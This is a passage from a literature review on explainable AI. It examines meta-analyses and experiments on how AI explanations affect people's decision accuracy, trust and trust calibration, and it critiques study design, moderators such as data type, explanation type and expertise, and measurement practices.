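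So the average probably doesn't hide a split that extreme. But the same calculation would give a prediction interval of about 0.01 to 0.37, and it is strange that both Rehman's correlation and Yu's correlational average lie above it. One possible reason is that Atf and Lewis took adjusted coefficients from some of the studies, and these are often much smaller than raw correlations. In Rehman's survey, perceived explainability and trust correlate at 0.53, but the path from explainability through understanding to trust has a coefficient of 0.135.

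Atf and Lewis call the correlation between explainability and trust "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results, where they cite a guide that classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. They also write that explainability bolsters trust, but a mixture of surveys and experiments cannot establish that causal direction.

The table puts the main estimates side by side as values of d, all converted from correlations.

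| | Transparency or explainability | Performance or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rehman, survey ratings | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Yu, correlational studies | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Yu, experimental studies | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Atf and Lewis, all designs | 0.40 | – |

The experimental estimate is the best available evidence on whether showing people more about an AI raises their trust in it. For the reasons above, it is probably somewhat too high for explanations alone, but it makes an average effect of zero unlikely.

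### Clinicians and newer systems

These averages are of little use for predicting how doctors will react. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, they increased or decreased trust depending on the explanation. They rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

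The five positive results are weaker than the count suggests, because the review does not describe random assignment in any of them. In the largest study, which covered 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who perceived an AI's results as explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. This is again a correlation between ratings. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but they were judging the change themselves and there was no comparison group. A third study surveyed ten physicians, a fourth gathered perceptions from 86 radiographers, and the fifth did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

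Gaube and colleagues used a more informative design, showing X-rays with and without annotations to 223 physicians, some of them radiologists. The annotations improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists (p = .042) but had no clear effect on either group's confidence in their final diagnosis. However, confidence in one's own diagnosis is not the same as trust in the AI, so this is also imperfect evidence about trust.

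Both mixed results come from Naiseh and colleagues, who worked with physicians and pharmacists on cancer prescriptions. Participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations, but did not consider the AI more competent because of them. In interviews, some said they skipped explanations that were long, redundant or slow to read, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones can undermine it. This is plausible, but the ten studies are too few and too different from each other to test it.

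The review by Abramson and colleagues covers more recent systems, including conversational AI in ten of its 33 studies. Twenty studies examine explainability, by far the most common design feature, and their results also conflict. Some found that heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, increased trust in complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down or left trust unchanged, and that showing several types together increased mental effort. The review does not count how many studies found an increase in trust and how many did not.

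Part of the conflict may come from how the studies measure trust. Only 21 of the 33 studies define it, and they take their definitions from nine different sources. In the most common definition, trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in an uncertain situation. In the next most common, it is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. A person can have the first kind of trust without the second, for instance if she expects an AI to be right about her tumour but would not accept treatment based on its diagnosis alone.

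The studies also don't all measure trust in the same thing. In one of them, on drones, people who found the AI more explainable expressed more trust in the engineers who had built it. Converting such results to a common scale cannot correct for this difference.

### Whether trust matches reliability

A higher trust rating also does not show that people's trust has become more accurate. Suppose people estimate how many of the next 100 answers will be right from a reliable AI and from an unreliable one.

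| | Reliable AI | Unreliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers actually right | 90 | 60 |
| Estimate without explanations | 70 | 65 |
| Estimate with explanations | 85 | 80 |

Explanations raise trust in both the reliable and the unreliable AI by 15 points. People then underestimate the reliable AI by 5 points instead of 20, so an experimenter who tested only that system would report that explanations improve calibration. They overestimate the unreliable AI by 20 points instead of 5, so an experimenter who tested only that system would report overtrust. In neither case do the explanations help people tell the two systems apart. People see a difference of 5 points between them with or without explanations, when the real difference is 30.

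Measuring calibration therefore requires systems or cases that differ in reliability, and a trust rating that researchers can compare with that reliability. The usual agreement scales don't provide such a rating, since an average of 4.1 out of 5 may be too much trust for one AI and too little for another.

Rehman's survey measured "trust calibration" by asking people whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. The answers correlated at 0.63 with trust itself. Someone who mistakenly trusted a poor system completely would score high on both. Rehman acknowledges this and cites research in which people overestimated the accuracy of AI outputs, particularly those that came with explanations. The survey is therefore evidence of how sure people are of their own judgement, but not of whether that judgement is good.

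Good calibration on average is also of limited help in judging individual answers. Someone who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time, and trusts every answer to that degree, has perfectly calibrated trust in the system but no idea which answers are wrong. The meta-analyses here pool levels of trust, so they don't estimate how explanations affect calibration, either for a whole system or from one answer to the next.

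### Is higher trust a benefit?

Many researchers think design should increase trust, because a good system helps nobody if people refuse to use it. In *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI Enabled Systems*, Bach, Khan and colleagues describe trust as a key factor in adoption. Hancock and colleagues report that military units have left robots in their boxes because the robots had a bad reputation or seemed complicated to operate. They conclude that training has to encourage trust in specific robots, starting from the design stage.

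Their main example could also support the opposite conclusion. In 2007 the US military deployed a robotic weapons system called SWORD in Iraq. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. The soldiers' distrust may have been an accurate response to an unreliable machine, and persuading them to trust it more could have endangered them.

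Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that trust in AI is not inherently beneficial, because trusting incorrect advice can harm a clinician's decisions just as distrusting correct advice can. Yu pooled two articles in which people who trusted an AI more performed worse on the task, with an average correlation of −0.38 (−0.50 to −0.26). In one of them, people with more trust relied more on incorrect predictions. Yu warns against generalizing from two articles, and the correlation could easily be positive with a more accurate AI.

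Atf and Lewis advise designers to aim for trustworthy systems rather than more trust, because designers control how trustworthy a system is but users choose whether to trust it. They distinguish selecting information to make people trust a system from giving people everything relevant and letting them decide. They also quote Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them and may create distrust. On this view, an explanation that lowers trust in a flawed AI succeeds, although a meta-analysis of trust ratings would record a negative effect.

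Kaplan and colleagues' findings make this objection more pressing. If a human-like appearance raises trust without making an AI more accurate, a designer can increase trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one. Kaplan and colleagues present their results as a way to build systems that raise or lower trust as required. This is useful to a designer who knows whether users trust a system too much or too little, but a designer who only wants more users could use it to raise trust in a bad system.

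The two sides are closer than these statements suggest. Hancock and colleagues also warn that very high trust leads to overreliance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues that unwarranted distrust leads people to ignore good advice. Both positions imply that more trust is good where people underestimate a system and harmful where they overestimate it. They disagree largely about which error is more common, a factual question that average trust ratings cannot settle. Researchers could test it by randomly giving people a more or a less reliable version of the same AI, with or without explanations, and comparing their trust with each version's record. Helpful explanations should widen the difference in trust between the two versions, even if average trust does not rise.

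## Why results differ between studies

The effects of AI explanations on accuracy, reliance and trust all vary between experiments, but only the accuracy results are comparable enough for a formal search for the causes. This involves testing for moderators, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects, such as the kind of data or the participants' expertise. How much moderators can explain depends on how much the results really differ.

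### Real differences and chance

The prediction interval from Schemmer and colleagues, −0.59 to 0.74, describes true effects. Published results will vary more widely because each also includes sampling error. For an experiment with 50 people per group, the range grows to about −0.7 to 0.9, so a new study could find clear harm or clear benefit. If two teams ran the same experiment at this size, their results would differ by more than 0.3 nearly three times in ten by chance alone.

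In the larger set that Haag pooled, I² is 50%, meaning that about half of the variation in results is beyond what chance would explain. That half could come from moderate differences across all settings or from a few unusual studies. If settings differ broadly, a developer has to test each new system, but if only a few studies are unusual, she can expect a gain close to the average of 0.09 unless her system is unusual too.

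Haag first attributes most of the variability in his 68 results to a few study conditions, because I² fell to 15% when he removed the five most extreme results. In his discussion, however, he describes the same results as "an amalgam of highly diverse results".

Some of the fall in I² was bound to happen. To estimate how much, suppose that the results follow a normal distribution, with no unusual studies, and are about equally precise. The table compares the fall expected under these assumptions with the actual fall.

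| | Share of Q from the five most extreme results | I² after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 36% | 27% |
| Haag's data | 45% | 15% |

About two thirds of the drop in I² would therefore occur even if no study were unusual. The remaining third is weak evidence of a few outliers, but it could also be due to chance. Moderate disagreement across many studies fits the evidence almost as well as a handful of outliers does.

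The five removed results probably include large gains as well as large losses. Removing them raised the average by only 0.01, but it would have risen by about 0.04 or more if all five had been unusually low.

Deleting results has an even stronger effect when there are fewer of them. Among the 11 comparisons from Schemmer and colleagues, removing two lowers I² from 57% to zero. One is the doubtful loss of 0.55 on the reoffending task, and removing it alone leaves I² at about 37%. The other is the gain of 1.36 from example-based explanations in insulin dosing. Its groups are tiny, but so are those behind several less extreme results. An analyst who deletes it for being extreme may discard the best clue to when explanations help. Setting a rule in advance, such as a minimum group size, would avoid deleting results just because they are extreme.

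Results in the comparison with unaided people vary widely, even without the most extreme ones. When Haag removed the three most extreme of 38 results, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.40, but I² fell only from 86% to 84%. Schemmer and colleagues report a prediction interval of −0.54 to 1.71 for the same comparison. Much of this variation is probably unrelated to the explanations, because some AI systems were far more accurate than the participants and others only slightly more. Any moderator found in this comparison may therefore reflect the value of the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

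### Text and tables

Data type, the most striking moderator in the literature, has this problem. Schemmer and colleagues split their comparisons with unaided people into tasks that used text, such as reviews, and tasks that used tabular data, such as a list of facts about a defendant.

| Data type | Effects | Articles | Average g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 23 | 4 | 0.72 (0.50 to 0.93) |
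| Tabular | 8 | 2 | 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26) |

Effects are significantly larger for text than for tabular data (p < 0.0001), and the suggested explanation is that people may find text more intuitive. But the test treats 31 effects as independent, although they come from only five articles. Bansal and colleagues contributed 14 of the text effects, and Liu and colleagues contributed three text effects and six tabular ones. When the effects are averaged within each article, the averages for the four text articles range from −0.29 to 1.44. The overall average is still about 0.6 higher for text, but with so few articles this difference could easily be due to chance.

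Data type also overlaps almost completely with subject matter. Seven of the eight tabular effects come from tasks about criminal defendants, whose future behaviour is hard for anyone to predict. The eighth, from the income task, is 0.78, which is higher than the average for text. The difference between data types could equally mean that AI support fails when people judge defendants.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence that data type matters, because one team tested the same kinds of explanation on both text and tabular data. People who had AI help with explanations were better than unaided people at guessing someone's profession from a short biography, with effect sizes of 0.62 to 0.69. On two tasks about defendants, the effect sizes ranged from −0.22 to 0.08. Differences between research teams can't explain this gap, but the tasks differ in more than data type. A biography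 usually contains strong clues to a profession, while an arrest record is a poor predictor of what someone will do next. Liu and colleagues suspect that the defendant tasks were too complex.

They also had no AI-only group, so their results cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. In the 11 comparisons that do have an AI-only group, text no longer has an advantage. The three text effects, all from the toxicity experiment, lie between −0.09 and 0.01, while the six tabular effects average about 0.08. These effects are too few to show that data type is irrelevant, but they don't support the idea that explanations work better on text.

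### Types of explanation

Haag tested a moderator in the more informative comparison with AI-only groups, by sorting the results by explanation type.

| Explanation type | Average g (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | < 0.01 |
| Example-based | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | 0.83 |

Each p-value compares the effect of one explanation type with zero, not with the effects of the other types, so these results don't show that feature attribution works and the others do not. The intervals for example-based and counterfactual explanations both contain the whole interval for feature attribution, so either type could be as effective as feature attribution.

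The difference in significance mostly reflects the amount of data. Judging by the widths of the intervals, there is six to eight times as much information about feature attribution as about either of the other two types. If example-based explanations also had a true effect of 0.11, their average would reach significance less than one time in five with so little data.

The right test compares the averages directly, and it finds no significant difference (p = 0.49). The average for feature attribution is 0.04 higher than for example-based explanations (interval about −0.18 to 0.26) and 0.13 higher than for counterfactuals (interval about −0.12 to 0.38). Haag's conclusion that explanation type does not systematically affect performance is too strong, because the data do not rule out a difference of 0.2 or 0.3, which would be larger than the average effect of explanations.

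The average for counterfactual explanations may also depend on one doubtful result, the loss of 0.55 on the reoffending task. Haag counts the anchor rules of Alufaisan and colleagues as counterfactuals, so the average may include this result. If it does, leaving it out would raise the average to roughly 0.1, about the same as for feature attribution.

### Fit between explanation and task

Explanation type might predict so little partly because the same explanation suits some tasks and not others. Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain conflicting results from experiments on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information displayed. When the display matches the task, they can use it directly. For example, a graph helps people see a trend, and a table helps them look up an exact value.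 When the display does not match the task, people have to translate one into the other, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

Haag uses the theory to interpret his results. A counterfactual asks people to imagine a different case, which may help someone who is exploring how a system behaves but slow down someone who has to sort comments quickly. He cites an experiment by Herm on medical images in which explanations of why the AI made a prediction were associated with less mental effort and better performance than counterfactuals or overviews of the model. But Haag did not rate how well the explanations in his 27 reports fit their tasks. Without such ratings, any result can be reconciled with the theory, because a reader can always call a failed explanation a poor fit. Testing the theory would require people to rate the fit before they know the results.

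*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies, from 52 publications, of saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an image, usually as a heatmap. Of the 47 studies that compare saliency maps with no explanation, 26 report a benefit, 14 report a negative effect and 33 report no effect. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report several outcomes, such as a benefit on some images and a negative effect on others. Müller warns against reading much into these numbers, and only about half of the 68 studies report any statistical analysis.

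Müller finds a clearer pattern when she sorts the studies by task. Saliency maps were most consistently useful for detecting that an AI relied on the wrong feature. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether these were everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues, the maps made no difference when people estimated ages from faces. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

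Her explanation is that a saliency map shows which area of an image the AI uses but not how it uses it, so the map should help only when the hard part is knowing which area that is. Colin and colleagues come closest to testing this. People had to predict the AI's output in all three of their experiments, but each experiment had a different purpose. Saliency maps helped when the AI relied on a misleading feature and when people had to learn how it told similar leaves apart. They did not help people understand why the AI confused categories that look alike. In such cases, the map highlights much the same area whether the AI is right or wrong.

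The pattern is plausible, but Müller derived her categories from the studies and their outcomes instead of fixing them in advance, which makes a good fit easy to achieve. The pattern is more useful for deciding what to test next than as evidence for the theory.

In older research on visual inspection, highlighting the right area reliably helped people find targets such as weapons or faults, though highlighting the wrong area made them perform worse. Saliency maps should therefore help people who search an image for something small. Müller could not test this prediction, because the available studies of target detection did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI.

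### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, made that separation in two preregistered experiments with professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers had 35 minutes to check 200 images of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per image. Of the 200 boards, 28 were defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where a defect might be.

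In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. They too saw either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap. Because defects and lesions were rare, Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of people's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on normal images.

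| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points among workers (about 3 to 12) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (about 1 to 8), and neither group took longer to decide. These effects are large for this literature. If the groups were about equal in size, g is roughly 1.0 for workers and 0.5 for radiologists, compared with an average of 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis. The result for workers lies outside the prediction intervals from both meta-analyses, but its own interval starts at a g of about 0.4, so the true effect could be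 much closer to those in other studies.

The workers' results fit the prediction about location well. A low score does not show where on a crowded circuit board to look, and the workers found more defects with the heatmap. The radiologists' results fit less well, because the radiologists found exactly as many lesions with the heatmap as without it. Their gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% of normal X-rays with the score alone to about 23% with the heatmap. One possible reason is that a heatmap that highlights nothing suspicious reassures people, but the experiment did not test this.

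Senoner and colleagues expected explanations to help experts follow the AI's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. The workers did both, but radiologists who saw heatmaps followed wrong predictions more often, so the heatmaps mainly made the AI more convincing to them. The radiologists' accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right.

Both experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to wrong predictions, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes in each set of images. On average, radiologists with heatmaps followed about four more correct predictions than those without, and about 0.3 more wrong ones. Nearly all of the workers' gain came from overruling fewer correct predictions, about ten fewer per person, and they followed only about 0.5 fewer wrong ones. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that heatmaps help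 people use a fairly accurate AI in visual inspection, but weak evidence that they help people catch its errors.

They also do not show that fit is the reason. Testing that would require adding the same kind of heatmap to a task in which people already know where to look. Other medical results also make the account harder to accept. Müller finds that saliency maps usually did not help doctors classify images. Senoner and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by only 1.5 points over AI predictions alone, and suggest that the participants trusted the AI less because some of them saw a deliberately biased system. That may be right, but a difference in fit does not obviously explain the small improvement.

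### Expertise

Most experiments on explanations recruit laypeople, which Senoner and colleagues consider a major limitation. They argue that experts can judge whether the AI is right by comparing its explanation with what they know about the task. If so, explanations should help experts more than laypeople, and the average effect in the meta-analyses could be small because most participants were laypeople.

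The researchers' own data give little support to the idea that the factory workers' knowledge explains the large effect. They repeated the circuit-board experiment with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The difference of 1.4 points has an interval of about −4 to 7. For the share of defects found, the gains were 11.3 and 11.0 points. People with no experience of circuit boards apparently gained nearly as much, perhaps because everyone had a picture of a faultless board to compare with, so the task seems a better explanation.

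Comparing factory workers with online participants is useful because both groups had the same task and the same type of explanation. The comparison is still weaker than a randomized one because the groups also differ in pay, surroundings and reasons for taking part, and any of these could hide an effect of expertise.

Other direct evidence is scarce. Only one of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested the effect of subject expertise. In that study, Famiglini and colleagues had radiologists look for bone fractures with different styles of saliency map. More experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to mark whether a fracture was present or absent. These results suggest that experts and novices need different displays, but they don't show that experts benefit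 more.

In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, annotations clearly improved accuracy only among physicians who were not radiologists. Experts may gain little from a highlight on something they would have noticed anyway.

Two studies in Müller's review examined knowledge of AI, which is a separate kind of expertise. When looking for faults in a model, AI specialists used saliency maps more than people with less experience did. On a simple image classification task, specialists benefited no more than laypeople. Experience with AI may affect average accuracy less than it affects how people respond to persuasive explanations, as in the small groups that Spillner and colleagues studied.

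### Comparing within a study

Every moderator that reviewers compare across studies has the same weakness as data type, because researchers do not choose tasks, participants and explanations independently. Someone who studies radiologists will use medical images, a specialised AI and probably heatmaps, while someone who recruits online will choose a task that needs no training. If radiologists benefit more from explanations, any of these differences could be responsible. Statistical adjustment helps little when there are only a few dozen studies and many features vary together. Haag could not test prediction accuracy, AI literacy or trust as moderators, because most studies did not report them or hardly differed on them.

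An experiment can avoid this by varying the moderator itself. Suppose that researchers randomly assign people to search for a defect (task A) or to rate how serious a visible defect is (task B), and to see heatmaps or not. The quantity of interest is the difference between two effects:

$$\Delta=(\bar{x}_{A,\text{explained}}-\bar{x}_{A,\text{AI-only}})-(\bar{x}_{B,\text{explained}}-\bar{x}_{B,\text{AI-only}})$$

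The people, boards, interface and AI are the same throughout, so they cannot explain a difference between the two effects. Only the tasks differ, and researchers can choose tasks that are alike except in whether location is the hard part.

Such tests are rare partly because they need many people. For the same total sample, Δ has four times the variance of a single effect, because each of its four means comes from only a quarter of the participants. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% power would take about 3,100 people, far more than any experiment described here recruited.

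Comparisons across studies are still useful for finding factors that might explain why results differ. Müller points out that looking only within studies exaggerates the importance of the factors researchers tend to vary. About four fifths of the studies in her review varied the explanation method, and about half of all the studies found that it made a difference. Few used more than one task, so comparisons within studies alone would have missed the task's influence.

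Much of the data needed for a better comparison of explanation types may already exist. Haag excluded 82 reports because they lacked an unaided or AI-only group, and many of these presumably compare explanations with each other on the same task and with the same AI. A meta-analyst could pool the differences measured within each study instead of inferring them from averages over different sets of experiments.

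## How user studies of explanations are designed

Most papers on explanation methods contain no experiment with people, which limits what meta-analyses can pool. The existing experiments mostly recruit laypeople, and they measure trust more often than the quality of decisions.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found the papers by searching titles for words such as "explain" and "interpretable". Only 22% included a user study. A third supported their method only with examples that looked reasonable. Automated tests became slightly more common over the period, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

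Only about 16 of the 312 papers, or 23% of those with user studies, had domain experts use the method in a real application.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a far lower figure. They searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. A narrower search for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, tested an explanation method on people.

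The two percentages differ mainly because Nauta and colleagues read every paper in their sample, whereas Suh and colleagues read only the 253 and counted the other 18,001 as untested. Suh and colleagues' narrower search required "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "study" or "participant", so it would have missed an abstract that described "a user study with 60 participants". Haag alone found 235 reports of such tests, nearly twice as many as the 128, although his search probably ran later.

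The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound, and the true share may be much higher. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a test with people, but their data don't rule out a larger error.

Every paper in Nauta and colleagues' sample proposes a new way of explaining a model, whereas the Scopus search also picks up papers by scientists who use an existing method to study their own data and have no users in mind. Suh and colleagues acknowledge such papers but expect them to be a small minority. One in five is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences, but the share for the whole literature is unknown.

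Suh and colleagues' findings about the papers they did read are more reliable. After they removed 16 off-topic papers, 237 remained whose titles or abstracts suggested some kind of human evaluation, but 109 of these (46%) contained none. Some of the 109 had only compared the method's output with labels that people had produced earlier, and others argued that the model was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 did not report the number of participants.

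Some researchers defend automated tests by arguing that user studies can favour the wrong explanations. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A heatmap over the water describes the classifier correctly, but participants may prefer a heatmap over the ship because it matches their own reasoning. A researcher can avoid this problem with an automated test, such as randomising the model's internal parameters and checking whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot be describing the model.

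This is a good argument for checking explanations automatically before showing them to anyone. User studies are still necessary, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model but useless to the person reading it. The low rate of testing also limits the meta-analyses. Their averages cover only methods that somebody thought worth testing on people, and untested methods could well do worse.

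### What the reviews count

Several research teams have reviewed the existing user studies, and two of these reviews describe what the studies measured in enough detail to compare. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 papers, and *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 107.

Other reviews cover a narrower or different set of studies. *Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026) covers only information systems research, which studies how organisations and consumers use technology. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) concentrates on decisions people make with AI help, especially about text. The survey by Lai and colleagues also covers AI-assisted decisions, but includes experiments without explanations.

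| Review | Studies | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | 97 | User studies at nine AI and human-computer interaction conferences over about five years |
| Reinhard and colleagues | 107 | Experiments from 2000 to May 2025, found in 20 journals and conferences on information systems and human-computer interaction, or through citations |
| Herz and Klesel | 44 | Information-systems studies with human participants |
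| Lai and colleagues | 124 | Studies of AI-assisted decisions, with or without explanations |
| Müller | 68 | User studies of saliency maps |

The totals are a poor measure of the size of the literature. Herz and Klesel found fewer than half as many studies as Reinhard and colleagues in the same year, but most of Reinhard and colleagues' 107 experiments come from human-computer interaction, which Herz and Klesel left out. Adding the totals would also count some experiments several times. *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori) has a total of 101, and *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Pannasch, 2025) has a total of 65. Both probably overlap with the other reviews too.

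The two detailed reviews also differ on what researchers usually measure. The counts below come from adding up the reviews' published lists of papers, and one paper can appear in several rows.

| Outcome | Rong and colleagues (97 papers) | Reinhard and colleagues (107 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 (32%) | 51 (48%) |
| Understanding | 44 (45%) | 19 to 29 (18–27%) |
| Performance | 20 (21%) | 35 (33%) |
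| Acceptance of advice | Included in trust | 37 (35%) |
| Recognising wrong advice | No separate count | 7 (7%) |

(The range for understanding arises because Reinhard and colleagues list understanding of the AI and understanding of the explanation separately, and some papers may measure both.)

The choice of outlets probably explains much of the gap. Rong and colleagues include machine learning conferences, where researchers often want to know whether people can work out what a model does. Reinhard and colleagues search information-systems journals, where researchers are more interested in whether people will adopt a product. The two groups also define performance differently. Rong and colleagues count only cases in which a person sees the AI's prediction and makes the final decision, while Reinhard and colleagues also count outcomes such as investment returns.

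On either count, at most about a third of the studies measure how well people perform. Pooled estimates of accuracy therefore draw on a minority of the studies, even before meta-analysts exclude any with missing numbers or an unsuitable design.

### Who takes part, and in what setting

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of user studies recruit non-experts. Reinhard and colleagues found that online experiments are the most common and that few researchers run experiments offline or in the field. Their coding scheme lists four sources of participants (universities, Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific and the survey company Qualtrics) and has no category for hospitals, banks or other workplaces.

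Studies with laypeople usually recruit dozens or hundreds of participants. A table in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists studies with 46, 163 and 180 general users. Studies usually include far fewer experts. One in the same table combined 161 non-experts with three machine learning specialists, and Suh and colleagues found several papers with only two or three domain experts. They also found that many papers recruited college students to test systems meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists.

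Recruiting laypeople is reasonable when the system is for the public or when the researcher is testing something that should hold for everyone. It is a problem when researchers use laypeople's results in place of professionals' results. Reinhard and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Chew in which laypeople tended to rely too much on AI advice, and counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both laypeople and experts. An experimenter who had tested only laypeople could not have known that the explanations also helped experts.

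Many researchers do record participants' expertise. Most ask participants to rate their own knowledge, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which recommends objective indicators as well. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for objective measures because people may not know how much they understand. Suh and colleagues cite a study in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped to design.

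Experiments also seldom investigate how the person or the task affects the results. Of the 107 experiments reviewed by Reinhard and colleagues, 19 consider domain expertise, 12 consider technical knowledge and nine consider task complexity. This is one reason reviewers have so little data for testing these features as moderators. Repeating an existing experiment with a different group of people would help more than running a new one with a different task, because the results would be directly comparable. Senoner and colleagues did this when they gave the circuit-board task to online participants.

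#### Simulated AI systems

Reinhard and colleagues found that only a few researchers use a working AI system in their studies, while many use mock-ups, written scenarios or a hidden person who plays the part of the AI. A mock-up lets the researcher decide exactly when the AI will be wrong, whereas a participant using a real classifier may see hardly any mistakes.

The drawback of this control is that a mock-up has no model for the explanation to describe. The researcher invents the explanation, so the experiment tests a way of presenting reasons rather than a method for extracting them. If a real method produces vague or misleading output when its model fails, an experiment with tidy invented explanations will not reveal this. Results from mock-ups are therefore better evidence about how people respond to a format than about whether a particular method is worth using.

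Berger and colleagues found that the experiments are also short, and Reinhard and colleagues call for more research on long-term effects. A single short session can show how people react to an explanation they are seeing for the first time, but not whether they would still read such explanations after several months.

#### Types of explanation

Reinhard and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer.

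| Question or content | Example | Experiments (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Highlighted words | 74 |
| What similar cases are there? | Comparable patients | 23 |
| How sure is the AI? | Confidence score | 17 |
| How does the AI work overall? | Summary of the whole model | 16 |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual | 14 |

The largest category includes written reasons and decision trees as well as feature attribution, so 74 is an upper limit for feature attribution. The overall pattern still matches Nauta and colleagues' finding that feature importance was the most common type among new methods and that most methods explain single predictions. It also explains why Haag had so much more data on feature attribution than on examples or counterfactuals.

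Only six of the 107 experiments combine several explanations. Products often show a confidence score, highlighted evidence and a written reason on the same screen, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A person who has already seen a confidence score may learn little from a heatmap, or may find the two together more persuasive than either alone.

### Different names for the same measurement

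Even studies of the same kind of explanation can be hard to pool, because researchers use words such as "trust" and "usefulness" to mean different things. The two large reviews classify several common measures differently.

| What researchers measure | Heading in Rong and colleagues | Heading in Reinhard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often people accept advice | Trust | Acceptance of advice |
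| Satisfaction with the system | Usability | Utility |
| Mental effort | Usability | Cognitive load |
| Perceived fairness | Usability | Justice and fairness |

The first row matters most because an analyst who followed Rong and colleagues would combine agreement rates with answers to trust questionnaires, although the two are only weakly correlated. An explanation that raised trust ratings by half a standard deviation but left behaviour unchanged would then appear to have a large effect, a small one or none, depending on which measure each study used.

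The headings also overlap somewhat within a single review. Reinhard and colleagues classify overreliance as a kind of trust but put accepting or rejecting advice in a different category. They list perceived reliability under both trust and utility.

"Usefulness" is even harder to define. Reinhard and colleagues group perceived usefulness, competence, ease of use, prediction quality and satisfaction under "utility". Suppose that a long explanation makes an AI seem more competent (an effect of 0.4) but harder to use (−0.4). One experimenter measures competence and reports that explanations increase utility. Another measures ease of use and reports the opposite. Pooling the two results gives an average of zero and a high I², which a reader could mistake for conflicting evidence about the explanation, even though both experimenters are right.

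Measuring understanding raises a similar problem. Rong and colleagues report that explanations make people think they understand a model better, but have mixed effects on tests of what they understand. Such tests might ask a participant to predict the AI's output, which is a proxy task. Averaging the two kinds of measure would exaggerate how much people learn.

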